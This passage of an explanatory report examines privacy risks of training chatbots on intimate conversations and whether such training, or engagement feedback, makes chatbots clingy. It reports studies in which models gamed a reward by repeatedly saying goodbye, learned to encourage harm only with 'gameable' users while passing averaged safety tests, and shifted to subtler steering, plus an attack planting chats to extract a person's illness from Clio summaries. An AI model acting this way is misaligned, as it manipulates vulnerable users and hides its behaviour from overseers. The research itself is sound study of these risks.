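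Attackers with more information generally did better. Fine-tuning raised how often they correctly inferred a person's home city by about 5 percentage points when they knew only the name, and by about 15 when they had the original conversation with the personal details removed. But the gain was also nearly 15 points when they knew only the name and imitated the dataset's format, so knowing the format may help an attacker as much as knowing about the person's situation.

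Furukawa and Oprea tried to recover contact details rather than confessions. Their attacker sometimes starts with a summary of a person's symptoms and looks for an email address, but a user would be more afraid of someone who starts with a name and finds the symptoms. Their results show that fine-tuning can teach a model to link private facts to a name, but they did not measure how often someone with a name would be able to discover an illness or an affair.

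They also made sure the personal details appeared in the chatbot's replies. This matters a great deal because standard fine-tuning trains the model to predict the reply, with the user's message as context. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested the effect of where details appear by adding invented four-digit codes to bank customers' questions and the replies. They then fine-tuned an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on these examples. The code was always in the reply. In some runs it was also visible in the customer's message, and in others the researchers had blanked it out there.

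When a four-digit code was visible in the message, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, about what chance would give. When the code was only in the reply, median exposure reached the maximum possible, 13.3, by 16 appearances. The likely reason is that a model can be trained to produce a visible code by copying it, without storing it, but has to learn a code that is missing from the message.

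This finding favours users, because most of what they confide is in their own messages. Training on a reply that repeats "Marta" after the man has mentioned her should do little to make the model memorize the name. The danger is greater when the reply contains something that doesn't appear earlier in the training example. That could happen if a filter removed her name from his message but missed it in the reply, or if the chatbot took the name from a memory note that the developer left out of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test these situations, but both resemble the condition in which memorization was strongest.

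A test on hospital records also suggests that details found only in the input leak little. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to produce follow-up plans. Patients' and doctors' names could appear in the summaries but were irrelevant to the plans. They then gave each model the text just before a name. A 1-billion-parameter model completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When it was also given the name's first letter, it completed 25 correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but even then it produced only 15 different names.

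The user's side of a conversation is not always safe, though. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million samples from OLMo 2, an open model whose 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public, and looked for the training example closest in meaning to each sample. Many were close matches, and comparing the wording alone would have missed at least nine-tenths of them. The researchers also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not obviously encourage memorizing the questions. A user's message could serve as such a question in a chatbot's training.

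Most of the examples that Barbero and colleagues discuss are mathematics problems, and some of their matches contain different numbers from the original. Such a match still leaks a developer's valuable exercises, but a personal account with a different name and city may no longer be about the person who gave it. A confession reworded with its facts intact would still be harmful, though, and a test for exact copying would miss it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly notes that how much a model repeats verbatim doesn't necessarily predict what someone can find out by asking it plain questions. Barbero and colleagues' method does not directly work on closed chatbots, because it depends on control over formatting that companies don't give outsiders.

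Studies of customer-service bots show similar leaks from smaller systems. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes how a booking bot could output details such as the phone number a customer gave when reserving a table. In *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 raw dialogues often reproduced customers' preferences, such as price range and type of food. That test is less convincing, because it offered a list of options and its baseline was an older model without the same training. The fine-tuned model may simply have learned what diners usually want.

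### Detecting that a conversation was in the data

Researchers often measure the success of membership inference by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table shows the best result from four attacks on the largest model in *Hubble*, which was trained on 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

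| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An attacker could say almost nothing about a text that appeared once but could be almost certain about one that appeared 64 times. Wei and colleagues did not run this test on the planted chats, but the pattern was so similar across three kinds of text that it would probably hold for chats too.

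These attacks are fairly simple. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests a stronger one, which involves training many additional models for comparison. It could succeed on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under practical conditions. Few people outside a large laboratory could afford to repeat it on a modern chatbot.

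*TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack meant to identify training data barely beat chance on average, yet could identify some patients' records almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. The audit concerned images, so its numbers don't carry over to conversations, but a company could not use a low average to reassure a particular user.

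### What raises and lowers the risk

Repetition in the training data is the clearest danger, and removing duplicates can greatly reduce extraction. But in Szep and colleagues' hospital data, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Removing duplicates also wouldn't catch a story that a user retells in different words each night.

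Models memorize less of each item when the dataset is larger. In *Hubble*, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the planted text less than models trained on 100 billion, although both datasets contained the same number of copies. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *How much do language models memorize?* They estimate that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the data outgrows this capacity, models rely more on general patterns and memorize less about particular examples.

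If that estimate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is larger than any in the study, its capacity would be about 29 billion bits. That averages 0.06 bits per token over 500 billion tokens, far too little to store the text. But models don't divide their capacity evenly, and a six-digit code takes only 20 bits, so a model that can't store most of its training data could still store many short secrets.

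Bigger models generally memorize more from the same data. In *Hubble*, the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it than the 1-billion-parameter ones. Furukawa and Oprea gave their attack a summary of a person's circumstances and five guesses at that person's email address. Fine-tuning did not improve the attack's success rate on a model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by about 5 percentage points at 7 billion and 14 at 14 billion. The hospital study found a less regular pattern. Larger models tended to produce more names even before fine-tuning, and above 8 billion parameters fine-tuning did not consistently raise the number.

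The risk also depends on when the text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. Text planted in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. This suggests that conversations used in fine-tuning, which comes after pre-training, are at greater risk, and *TRAP* cites earlier studies in which fine-tuned models leaked personal information at higher rates. Within fine-tuning, the effect of timing depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights. With a constant rate, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a median exposure of 3.7 for codes placed early and the maximum of 13.3 for codes placed late. When the rate fell towards the end of training, as it often does in practice, the late codes were safer, with a median of 1.3 compared with 8.8 for the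 early codes.

Two findings about unusual details seem contradictory but probably describe different things. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model was more likely to memorize codes it couldn't work out from the context. Barbero and colleagues found that their models were more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones appeared elsewhere in training. A model may produce a typical story of relapse because thousands of people have told one, and this exposes nobody. The name, the date and the fourteen months would identify the man, and a model can't infer them from other people's stories.

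Training a model to behave as a chatbot appears to reduce leakage. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that the chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 models leaked much less training data than the base versions, possibly because developers had taught them to avoid unsafe disclosures. Further fine-tuning had no consistent effect and sometimes made leakage worse. Chat training may hide memorized text without removing it, which would help explain why an unusual prompt could extract such text from ChatGPT in 2023. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training, and it prevented extraction in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

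### From the experiments to a consumer chatbot

The man described his relapse once, in his own message, to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Nearly every factor that lowered the risk in these experiments applies to him. A stranger is very unlikely to get his story out of the model. The copy on the company's servers, which staff may read, is a bigger threat to his privacy.

A trained model could still reveal something a user confided only once, though this is very unlikely. In another of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 10,000 examples had to produce codes that the researchers had hidden from its input. When the data also contained other codes with many more copies, a code that appeared once typically ranked around 160th among 20,000 candidates, while one that appeared twice typically ranked first. A company that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand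 carefully chosen conversations about addiction could come much closer to these conditions than one that trained on billions of ordinary messages.

Suppose a woman talks to a companion app about her violent husband every night for eight months. His name, their children's names and the town they live in come up in hundreds of conversations. If the company trains on many of those conversations, her position is more like that of the people in the reworded biographies. The app may also bring up the children's names from its memory notes on evenings when she hasn't mentioned them, so the names could appear in its replies but not in her messages. And if the app has few users, her conversations make up a larger share of the training text. These studies don't show that such a model would reveal what she confided, but the results for the man give little reason to think it wouldn't.

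The husband might be the person most likely to try. He knows her name and much of her situation, and that kind of knowledge helped in Furukawa and Oprea's tests, but he would lack the word probabilities that their attack used. He would also have trouble telling a memorized fact from an invented one, because a chatbot can produce a plausible story about a violent marriage without having trained on hers. That uncertainty would give her only limited protection, since he could act on a story whether or not it was true. In at least one real case, a chatbot has exposed people's details. South Korea's Iruda, which its developer built from private messages, produced names and addresses.

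Outsiders can't determine how often today's chatbots reveal what users confided, because they can't inspect the training data. A company could test its own models by planting secrets, as Google did with Smart Compose, but one reassuring test would not be enough. When Schwarzschild and colleagues planted every code four times, the codes had a median exposure, a measure of memorization, of 3.4. When the data also included codes with more copies, those that appeared four times reached the maximum of 13.3. An auditor who ran only the first test could have concluded that the model was fairly safe. The researchers recommend testing with secrets visible, hidden and replaced, varying when they appear and which other secrets accompany them, and reporting exposure as well as successful extractions. A company that says it found no memorization should therefore publish its test methods.

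## Can the people behind the conversations be protected before training?

Before training, a company can reduce the risk of leaks by removing names, limiting how much a model learns from any one record, replacing real conversations with artificial ones, or leaving out intimate conversations. These measures protect against different people, and none removes the original conversations from the company's servers.

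### Removing the names

To see what de-identification can leave behind, suppose the man with the relapse had typed a little more than he did:

> I drank on Saturday, fourteen months after I left Hollins House. Marta sold her half of the Kirby bakery to pay for my stay, and I'm giving the speech at her wedding on the 14th.

A good filter might turn this into:

> I drank on Saturday, fourteen months after I left CLINIC. NAME sold her half of the TOWN bakery to pay for my stay, and I'm giving the speech at her wedding on DATE.

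A stranger would learn little from this about who he is, but Marta would recognize her brother at once, and so would her former business partner and many of the wedding guests. The filter could also remove the bakery, the wedding and the fourteen months, but a model would then have little left to learn about how to answer him.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposed three tests for anonymity in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Under these tests, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about that person. The man's message would probably fail all three. Few people fit the whole story, a wedding announcement could connect it to him, and anyone who made the connection would learn that he had relapsed. The EDPB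 also says that whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The same text might be anonymous for an outside researcher but not for the company that has his account.

Language models have made it easier for strangers to identify people. Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how a model with web search could match projects in these transcripts to published papers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues then tried to identify 33 of the scientists with an AI agent. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, though they could not fully verify the matches. It gave no name for the other 22.

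Scientists are easy to identify because they publish the work they talk about. Ordinary chats give a stranger less to search for. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) started from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions and selected 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy. With names, email addresses and file paths masked, an AI agent traced one of the 30 to a single person and narrowed most of the others only to a broad group. That is a low rate, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have many such conversations, and an ex-partner would know much more than the agent, which had only public information.

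Filters also miss some identifying details. *DelusionEval* (2026) is a test built from real conversations in which chatbots had encouraged users' delusions. The team ran two automated tools to find and replace identifiers. Eight members then read the selected passages and removed what the tools had missed, which no company could do for billions of messages.

### What the rest of the text reveals

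A conversation can also expose facts that the user never states. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues tested how much a model could work out from a single conversation. They took 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, with 80 at each of three levels of distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to treat personal information as private and deflect when something felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 only the transcript and asked it for up to three ranked guesses at each of 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

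GPT-5.4 found enough evidence to guess at about nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. These percentages cover only the attributes it guessed at. Across all 21 attributes, it recovered 33% of the average profile with its first guesses and 41% with all three. In the worst case, it recovered 15 attributes, describing a married 43-year-old mother who treated patients in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling within the past year. People in serious distress exposed no more than people in mild distress.

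In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes, and in 108 it inferred all six. An inference counts as correct if any of the model's three guesses is right, which is generous because one of the six attributes is a distress score with only three possible levels. Counting only first guesses, the model got the person's mental health conditions right in 92.5% of conversations, so it inferred at least one attribute in at least that many. Its first guess at how often the person felt depressed was right in only 32%, so it could have inferred all six in at most 77 conversations. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a model would be right without reading the conversation, which could be quite often for a yes-or-no question such as whether someone is in counselling.

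The artificial conversations also limit what the results show about real users. The researchers compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found almost the same number of attributes per conversation, 9.0 against 9.1, but a very different mix. The person's level of depression came up in 86% of the artificial conversations and 27% of the real ones, while sex came up in 25% of the artificial and 86% of the real, and age in 47% and 88%. The study therefore probably overstates how often a chat reveals depression and understates how often it reveals age and sex, which help identify the writer. Even the real transcripts are an imperfect guide, since people may talk differently to a counsellor than to a chatbot.

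Zaman and Garimella tested whether a model could infer users' traits from the real ChatGPT histories they had collected. They first removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The country score may be inflated, because their description of the filtering doesn't make clear whether they removed place names. The model also relied on stereotypes. It misclassified half the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and put no user aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. A company that used such guesses to target ads would expose some users' traits and be wrong about other users.

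An attacker needs the conversation itself to make these inferences, so the danger comes mainly from people who hold or read the training data. The extraction experiments showed that an outsider who can only query the trained model gets far less. Protecting against outsiders requires a different kind of safeguard.

### A limit on what training can learn

Differential privacy leaves the text alone and instead limits the effect of any one record on training, using this inequality:

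Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A is the training procedure, which is partly random. D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, such as the man's conversation. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete the start of his story with the name of his clinic. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely the record can make such a result, and delta (δ) is a tiny amount added to that limit.

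At an epsilon of 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If training without the man's conversation had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that names his clinic, training with it could raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus delta. The same epsilon could allow a 10% chance to rise to 74%, so the guarantee is much less reassuring for facts that a model could easily guess. At an epsilon of 0.1, e^ε is only about 1.1.

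The usual method calculates how each record would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined result. The cap stops an unusual confession from having an outsized effect, and the noise helps hide whatever effect remains. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that this protects against someone who has the weights, although a deployed chatbot gives its users only text. The method may therefore add more noise than a company that never releases its weights needs to protect against ordinary users.

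### One conversation or one person

A privacy guarantee for each conversation protects people unequally, because some have many more conversations than others. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives chatbot users as an example. If a training procedure guarantees a certain epsilon for each record, the simplest bound on the epsilon for someone with k records is k times as large.

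Suppose a company guarantees an epsilon of 0.1 per conversation, and the woman with the violent husband names him in 300 conversations. Her epsilon is 300 × 0.1 = 30, and e^30 is about 10 trillion, so the limit rules out almost nothing. Delta also grows, by a factor of about 100 trillion, which alone could make the guarantee meaningless. These figures are the worst case the guarantee allows, not a prediction that the model will leak her husband's name. Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for the usual training method. But the woman would have much weaker protection than the man who confided once and kept his epsilon of 0.1, even though she has more to fear.

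The alternative is to protect each user, so that D and D′ differ by everything one person wrote. A developer can limit how many conversations each person contributes, or combine a person's effects on the weights before capping them. This can make the model noticeably worse. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the Enron emails, treating each sender as one user and taking up to ten emails from each. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. It was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1. When they trained on book summaries and protected each book as a unit, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 to 27.3.

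Protecting each user still wouldn't cover what other people write about her. If her sister also confides in the chatbot about the marriage, those conversations count as another user's data.

### VaultGemma

When it was released in September 2025, Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred English words. The same document could be included up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

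The test for memorization was to give the model 50 tokens from a training text and check whether it produced the next 50. About a million such tests found no exact or near copies, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had memorized detectable amounts of their training text.

Training VaultGemma with differential privacy greatly reduced its quality. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

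| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3's newer design and training explain some of the gap, but Sinha and McKenna (2025), who worked on the model, say that private training now gives results like those of ordinary training about five years earlier. Google doesn't appear to have released a successor. The newest post listed on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page, from October 2026, is about private learning from federated data, which stays on users' devices.

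VaultGemma was trained on web pages, code and scientific articles, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on private chats. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on that sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many. The woman's account of her marriage would appear in many, because it is spread over hundreds of conversations. They say that protecting each user, rather than each sequence, would be better where a developer can tell whose data is whose, as a chatbot company usually can.

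A company could also apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The *VaultGemma* report warns that this leaves the pre-training data unprotected, including any personal details the model has already memorized. That is less of a problem if the company uses private conversations only for fine-tuning, because differential privacy would then cover all of them.

### Training on artificial conversations

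A developer can train on conversations written by a model instead of users' conversations. How well this protects users depends on what the writing model starts from. Wang and colleagues built their conversations from survey profiles, so they contained no chatbot user's story. If a company instead asked a model to reword the man's conversation, the bakery and the wedding might remain in the new version. In the experiment with planted biographies, models trained only on reworded versions still leaked details. Training the writing model with differential privacy would limit this, but would also reduce that model's quality.

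Artificial conversations may also teach a chatbot the wrong things about distress. In Wang and colleagues' study, simulated users' emotions shifted far less during a conversation than those of people in real counselling sessions. The simulated users also hedged and repeated themselves more, and named their symptoms more readily. A chatbot trained only on conversations like these might respond well to someone who says "I'm depressed" but badly to someone who complains about work for twenty minutes before mentioning that they have stopped eating.

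Better instructions could probably fix some of this, but a developer needs to know how real people talk in order to write them.

### Learning from patterns in many conversations

Anthropic tries to get that knowledge without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that has Claude summarize each conversation while leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Claude writes a description of each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. Analysts might see that many people ask how to tell their family about a relapse, but they would not see the man's message. In an audit covering 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final descriptions.

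In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool to Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study about 750,000 conversations. A third of these came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that is the only part for which Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) mentions limiting the sample to people who allowed training. Opting out of training may therefore not keep someone's chats out of this kind of study.

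Clio has no mathematical privacy guarantee like differential privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of it by planting conversations designed to make the group descriptions reveal a particular person's illness. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations at once.

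Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical. An attacker wouldn't know when a study was taking place or what it was about, and the planted text would have to be selected in random sampling and then pass human review. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance. The practical risk to any one user seems small, but the protection depends on the attack remaining difficult, and Anthropic plans to give more researchers access.

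This kind of analysis can come with a privacy guarantee. *SHIP* (2026) describes Urania, a system developed at Google, as a version of Clio with differential privacy. Google has used Urania to study what people ask its image generator to make, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Slides published by USENIX (2026) give an epsilon of 1 per user for one step of a related Google system that analyses AI features on people's devices. The noise added for privacy does less damage to this kind of analysis than to chatbot training, because analysts need only broad counts and common themes.

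Descriptions of groups of conversations can guide the writing of artificial ones, much as Anthropic used patterns of pushback to write training scenarios about relationships. But these descriptions can mislead. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals.

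### Leaving intimate conversations out

A company could choose not to train on intimate conversations. Anything it excluded could not leak from the model, however often the user repeated it. But the company would first have to recognize these conversations, which is hard because people often disclose intimate things while asking for something else, such as a translation or a letter. A filter strict enough to catch most of them would also discard many harmless conversations. Developers would also need examples of intimate conversations to build and test the filter, although they could use a small set and keep it out of the chatbot's training.

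The main objection is that chatbots would learn less about helping people in distress, who would still use them. *DelusionEval* shows what real conversations can contribute. It checks for 16 behaviours that researchers had seen in chats with deluded users, including endorsing a delusion, telling users their ideas are very important and expressing romantic feelings for them. Nobody could have drawn up that list with much confidence without reading such chats.

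*DelusionEval* uses intimate conversations only to test chatbots, so, like Anthropic's work on relationship advice, it is a stronger reason to study these conversations than to train on them. Chatbots trained without them would probably still miss something, especially how people hint at danger before saying anything explicit. A company could measure the loss by training one model with intimate conversations and another without, then comparing how each responds to people in distress.

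If the loss turned out to be serious, the company could exclude intimate conversations by default, ask people to contribute theirs, and fine-tune on this smaller set with a guarantee for each person. But the volunteers would not be typical. A man hiding a relapse from his sister is unlikely to offer his conversation, so the chatbot would learn least about people like him.

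## Does training on intimate conversations make chatbots seek attachment?

Even if a model never reveals what someone confided, training on intimate conversations could change how the chatbot treats other users. The main worry is attachment-seeking behaviour, replies that encourage a user to bond with the chatbot, rely on it or keep talking to it. Such replies are often sycophantic too, but a chatbot can flatter a user without encouraging attachment, or contradict a user and then plead with them to stay. Researchers have measured sycophancy and engagement far more often than attachment, so much of the evidence is indirect.

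Some of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees had encountered this behaviour in general-purpose chatbots. One, who had once told a chatbot to shut up, complained that it "won't let you have the last word". Another told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it promised not to bother them. Several had written standing instructions against flattery, which they called "glazing". The eight participants who kept diaries recorded sessions lasting from fifteen minutes to four hours. One man who cut back after using a chatbot for hours at a time noticed "a little bit of withdrawal".

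Vecchione and colleagues blame systems built for engagement. Their participants could report how the chatbot behaved but couldn't see whether its training, its instructions or another product decision caused that behavior.

### Two possible causes

Chats with companion apps can include declarations of love, jealousy and pleas not to leave, and a model trained to imitate them could learn to write the same way. A model could also learn this behaviour from user feedback. If people stay longer, come back or press thumbs-up after a clinging reply, training on those reactions will make clinging replies more common, whatever text the model learned from. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that the possessive behaviour some Replika users have described on Reddit comes from objectives that maximize engagement and from training text full of jealousy from online forums and fiction.

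Fine-tuning usually trains a model on the chatbot's side of a conversation, so a model fine-tuned on the man's account of his relapse would mostly learn to imitate the chatbot's replies. This narrows the content hypothesis, because intimate conversations would teach clinging mainly if the replies in them were already clinging. Such replies are more likely in a companion app's records than in a general assistant's. Models are also trained on many novels and forum posts during pre-training, so they can probably write a clinging reply before they are trained on any private chats.

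### How a preference becomes a habit

Suppose the man writes that he is going to bed and will ring Marta in the morning. Reply A begs him not to go yet and tells him that Marta will never understand him as the chatbot does. Reply B says that ringing her sounds right and wishes him good night. A reward model gives each reply a score, r, and a standard formula connects the scores to people's preferences. Meta uses it to train its social chatbots, as Nie, Guan and colleagues explain in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026):

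P(A over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If 70% of users prefer the clinging reply, the gap between the scores must be ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, which stops the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. With a penalty weight of β, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

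new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((rA − rB) / β)

If the two replies start out equally likely, the old odds are 1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the new odds are e^(0.85 / 0.5), or about 5.4 to 1, so the model gives the clinging reply about 84% of the time. Only 70% of users preferred that reply, and the 30% who disliked it now get it too. A weight of 1 would have kept the figure at 70%, and a weight of 0.25 would have raised it to 97%. The engineers who set the weight therefore have a large influence on how often the model gives the clinging reply.

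The effect also depends on how often the model gave the clinging reply before this training. If the original model gave it only 1% of the time, the same training at a weight of 0.5 would raise that to about 5%. If the model had first learned from companion chats to give it 10% of the time, the result would be about 38%. The two causes can therefore work together, with the content of the chats making clinging replies more common and feedback increasing them further.

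### Rewarding engagement in real products

Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on Chai users' reactions to earlier replies, drawing on a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same. The researchers assigned new users to different versions and followed them for thirty days. The table compares three reward models with the same chatbot without one.

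| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user would keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. Replies that make a conversation hard to leave may not make people want to come back later. The higher return rates could equally reflect attachment or better stories.

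Irvine and colleagues also compared two versions of the chatbot that were fine-tuned differently. Switching to the second version lengthened conversations by 16.7%, while adding a reward model lengthened them by 37.2%. This is a rare comparison between the effects of training text and feedback, and feedback had more than twice the effect. But it involved only one change of text, and it measured conversation length, which also depends on factors unrelated to affection. For example, delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

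Meta has gone further and trained the chatbot itself. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta trained new versions partly on filtered conversations from these services. The main reward came from annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. To choose training examples, Meta also used predictions of whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

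These results show that a company can train on real social conversations and get people to use the chatbot more. They don't separate the two hypotheses, because Meta trained each new version on new conversations and new reactions at once. Higher engagement doesn't show that the characters had become clingier either, because Meta was also training the model to avoid needless refusals and repetitive phrases, which would make any chatbot more pleasant to use.

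### When the reward was a heart

Another Meta experiment produced nearly the opposite of clinging. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much the reward model's score counted alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

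Giving the love score a small weight raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7%, and tripling the weight raised it by 28%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies became more cheerful, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the smaller weight and 16% at the larger.

The model also learned to game the reward. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The word appeared in 0.72% of the ordinary version's replies and 2.8% of the most heavily trained version's. The latter sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Replies from both love-trained versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary version's.

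So feedback teaches a chatbot whatever tends to earn the particular signal, which isn't always holding on to people. If the man says he is going to bed, a chatbot trained on hearts might wish him a loving goodnight, while one trained on continued conversation might ask what he thinks Marta will say. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, yet training on hearts led the chatbot to end conversations early. They suggest trying retention and trust as rewards. Rewarding retention would encourage clinging much more directly.

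### Learning which users to exploit

The worked example treated users as one population, but a model can also use what people tell it to work out which reply will please each of them. Intimate conversations are full of such clues. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, another language model played users who told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and then rated the chatbot's replies. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", came across as gullible or overdependent and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest preferred sound advice.

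The chatbot began as an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been trained to behave safely, and at first it almost never encouraged harm. Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained it on its own replies, labelled according to the simulated ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harm with those users while still advising everyone else properly. The same problem appeared when the cue changed and no longer revealed that a user was gullible.

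The worked example shows why average figures might miss this. Suppose 90% of dependent users prefer the clinging reply but only 30% of other users do, and the model can tell them apart. With a penalty weight of 0.5 and equal starting odds, training would raise the rate of clinging replies to 99% for dependent users and cut it to 16% for everyone else. If dependent users were 2% of all users, the overall rate would fall from 50% to 17%, and the company might conclude it had solved the problem. Similarly, when 2% of the users in Williams and colleagues' study were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

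Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in a separate test with a booking assistant, it also led the chatbot to replace open lies with subtler ways of steering users.

This experiment strongly supports the feedback hypothesis, because the model learned from its own replies and not from anyone's real confessions. But the simulated users were designed to reward bad advice, and the therapy conversations lasted one turn. Williams and colleagues also measured only whether the chatbot encouraged dangerous plans, such as having a drink. They did not measure whether it begged for company, which would also exploit a user's weakness.

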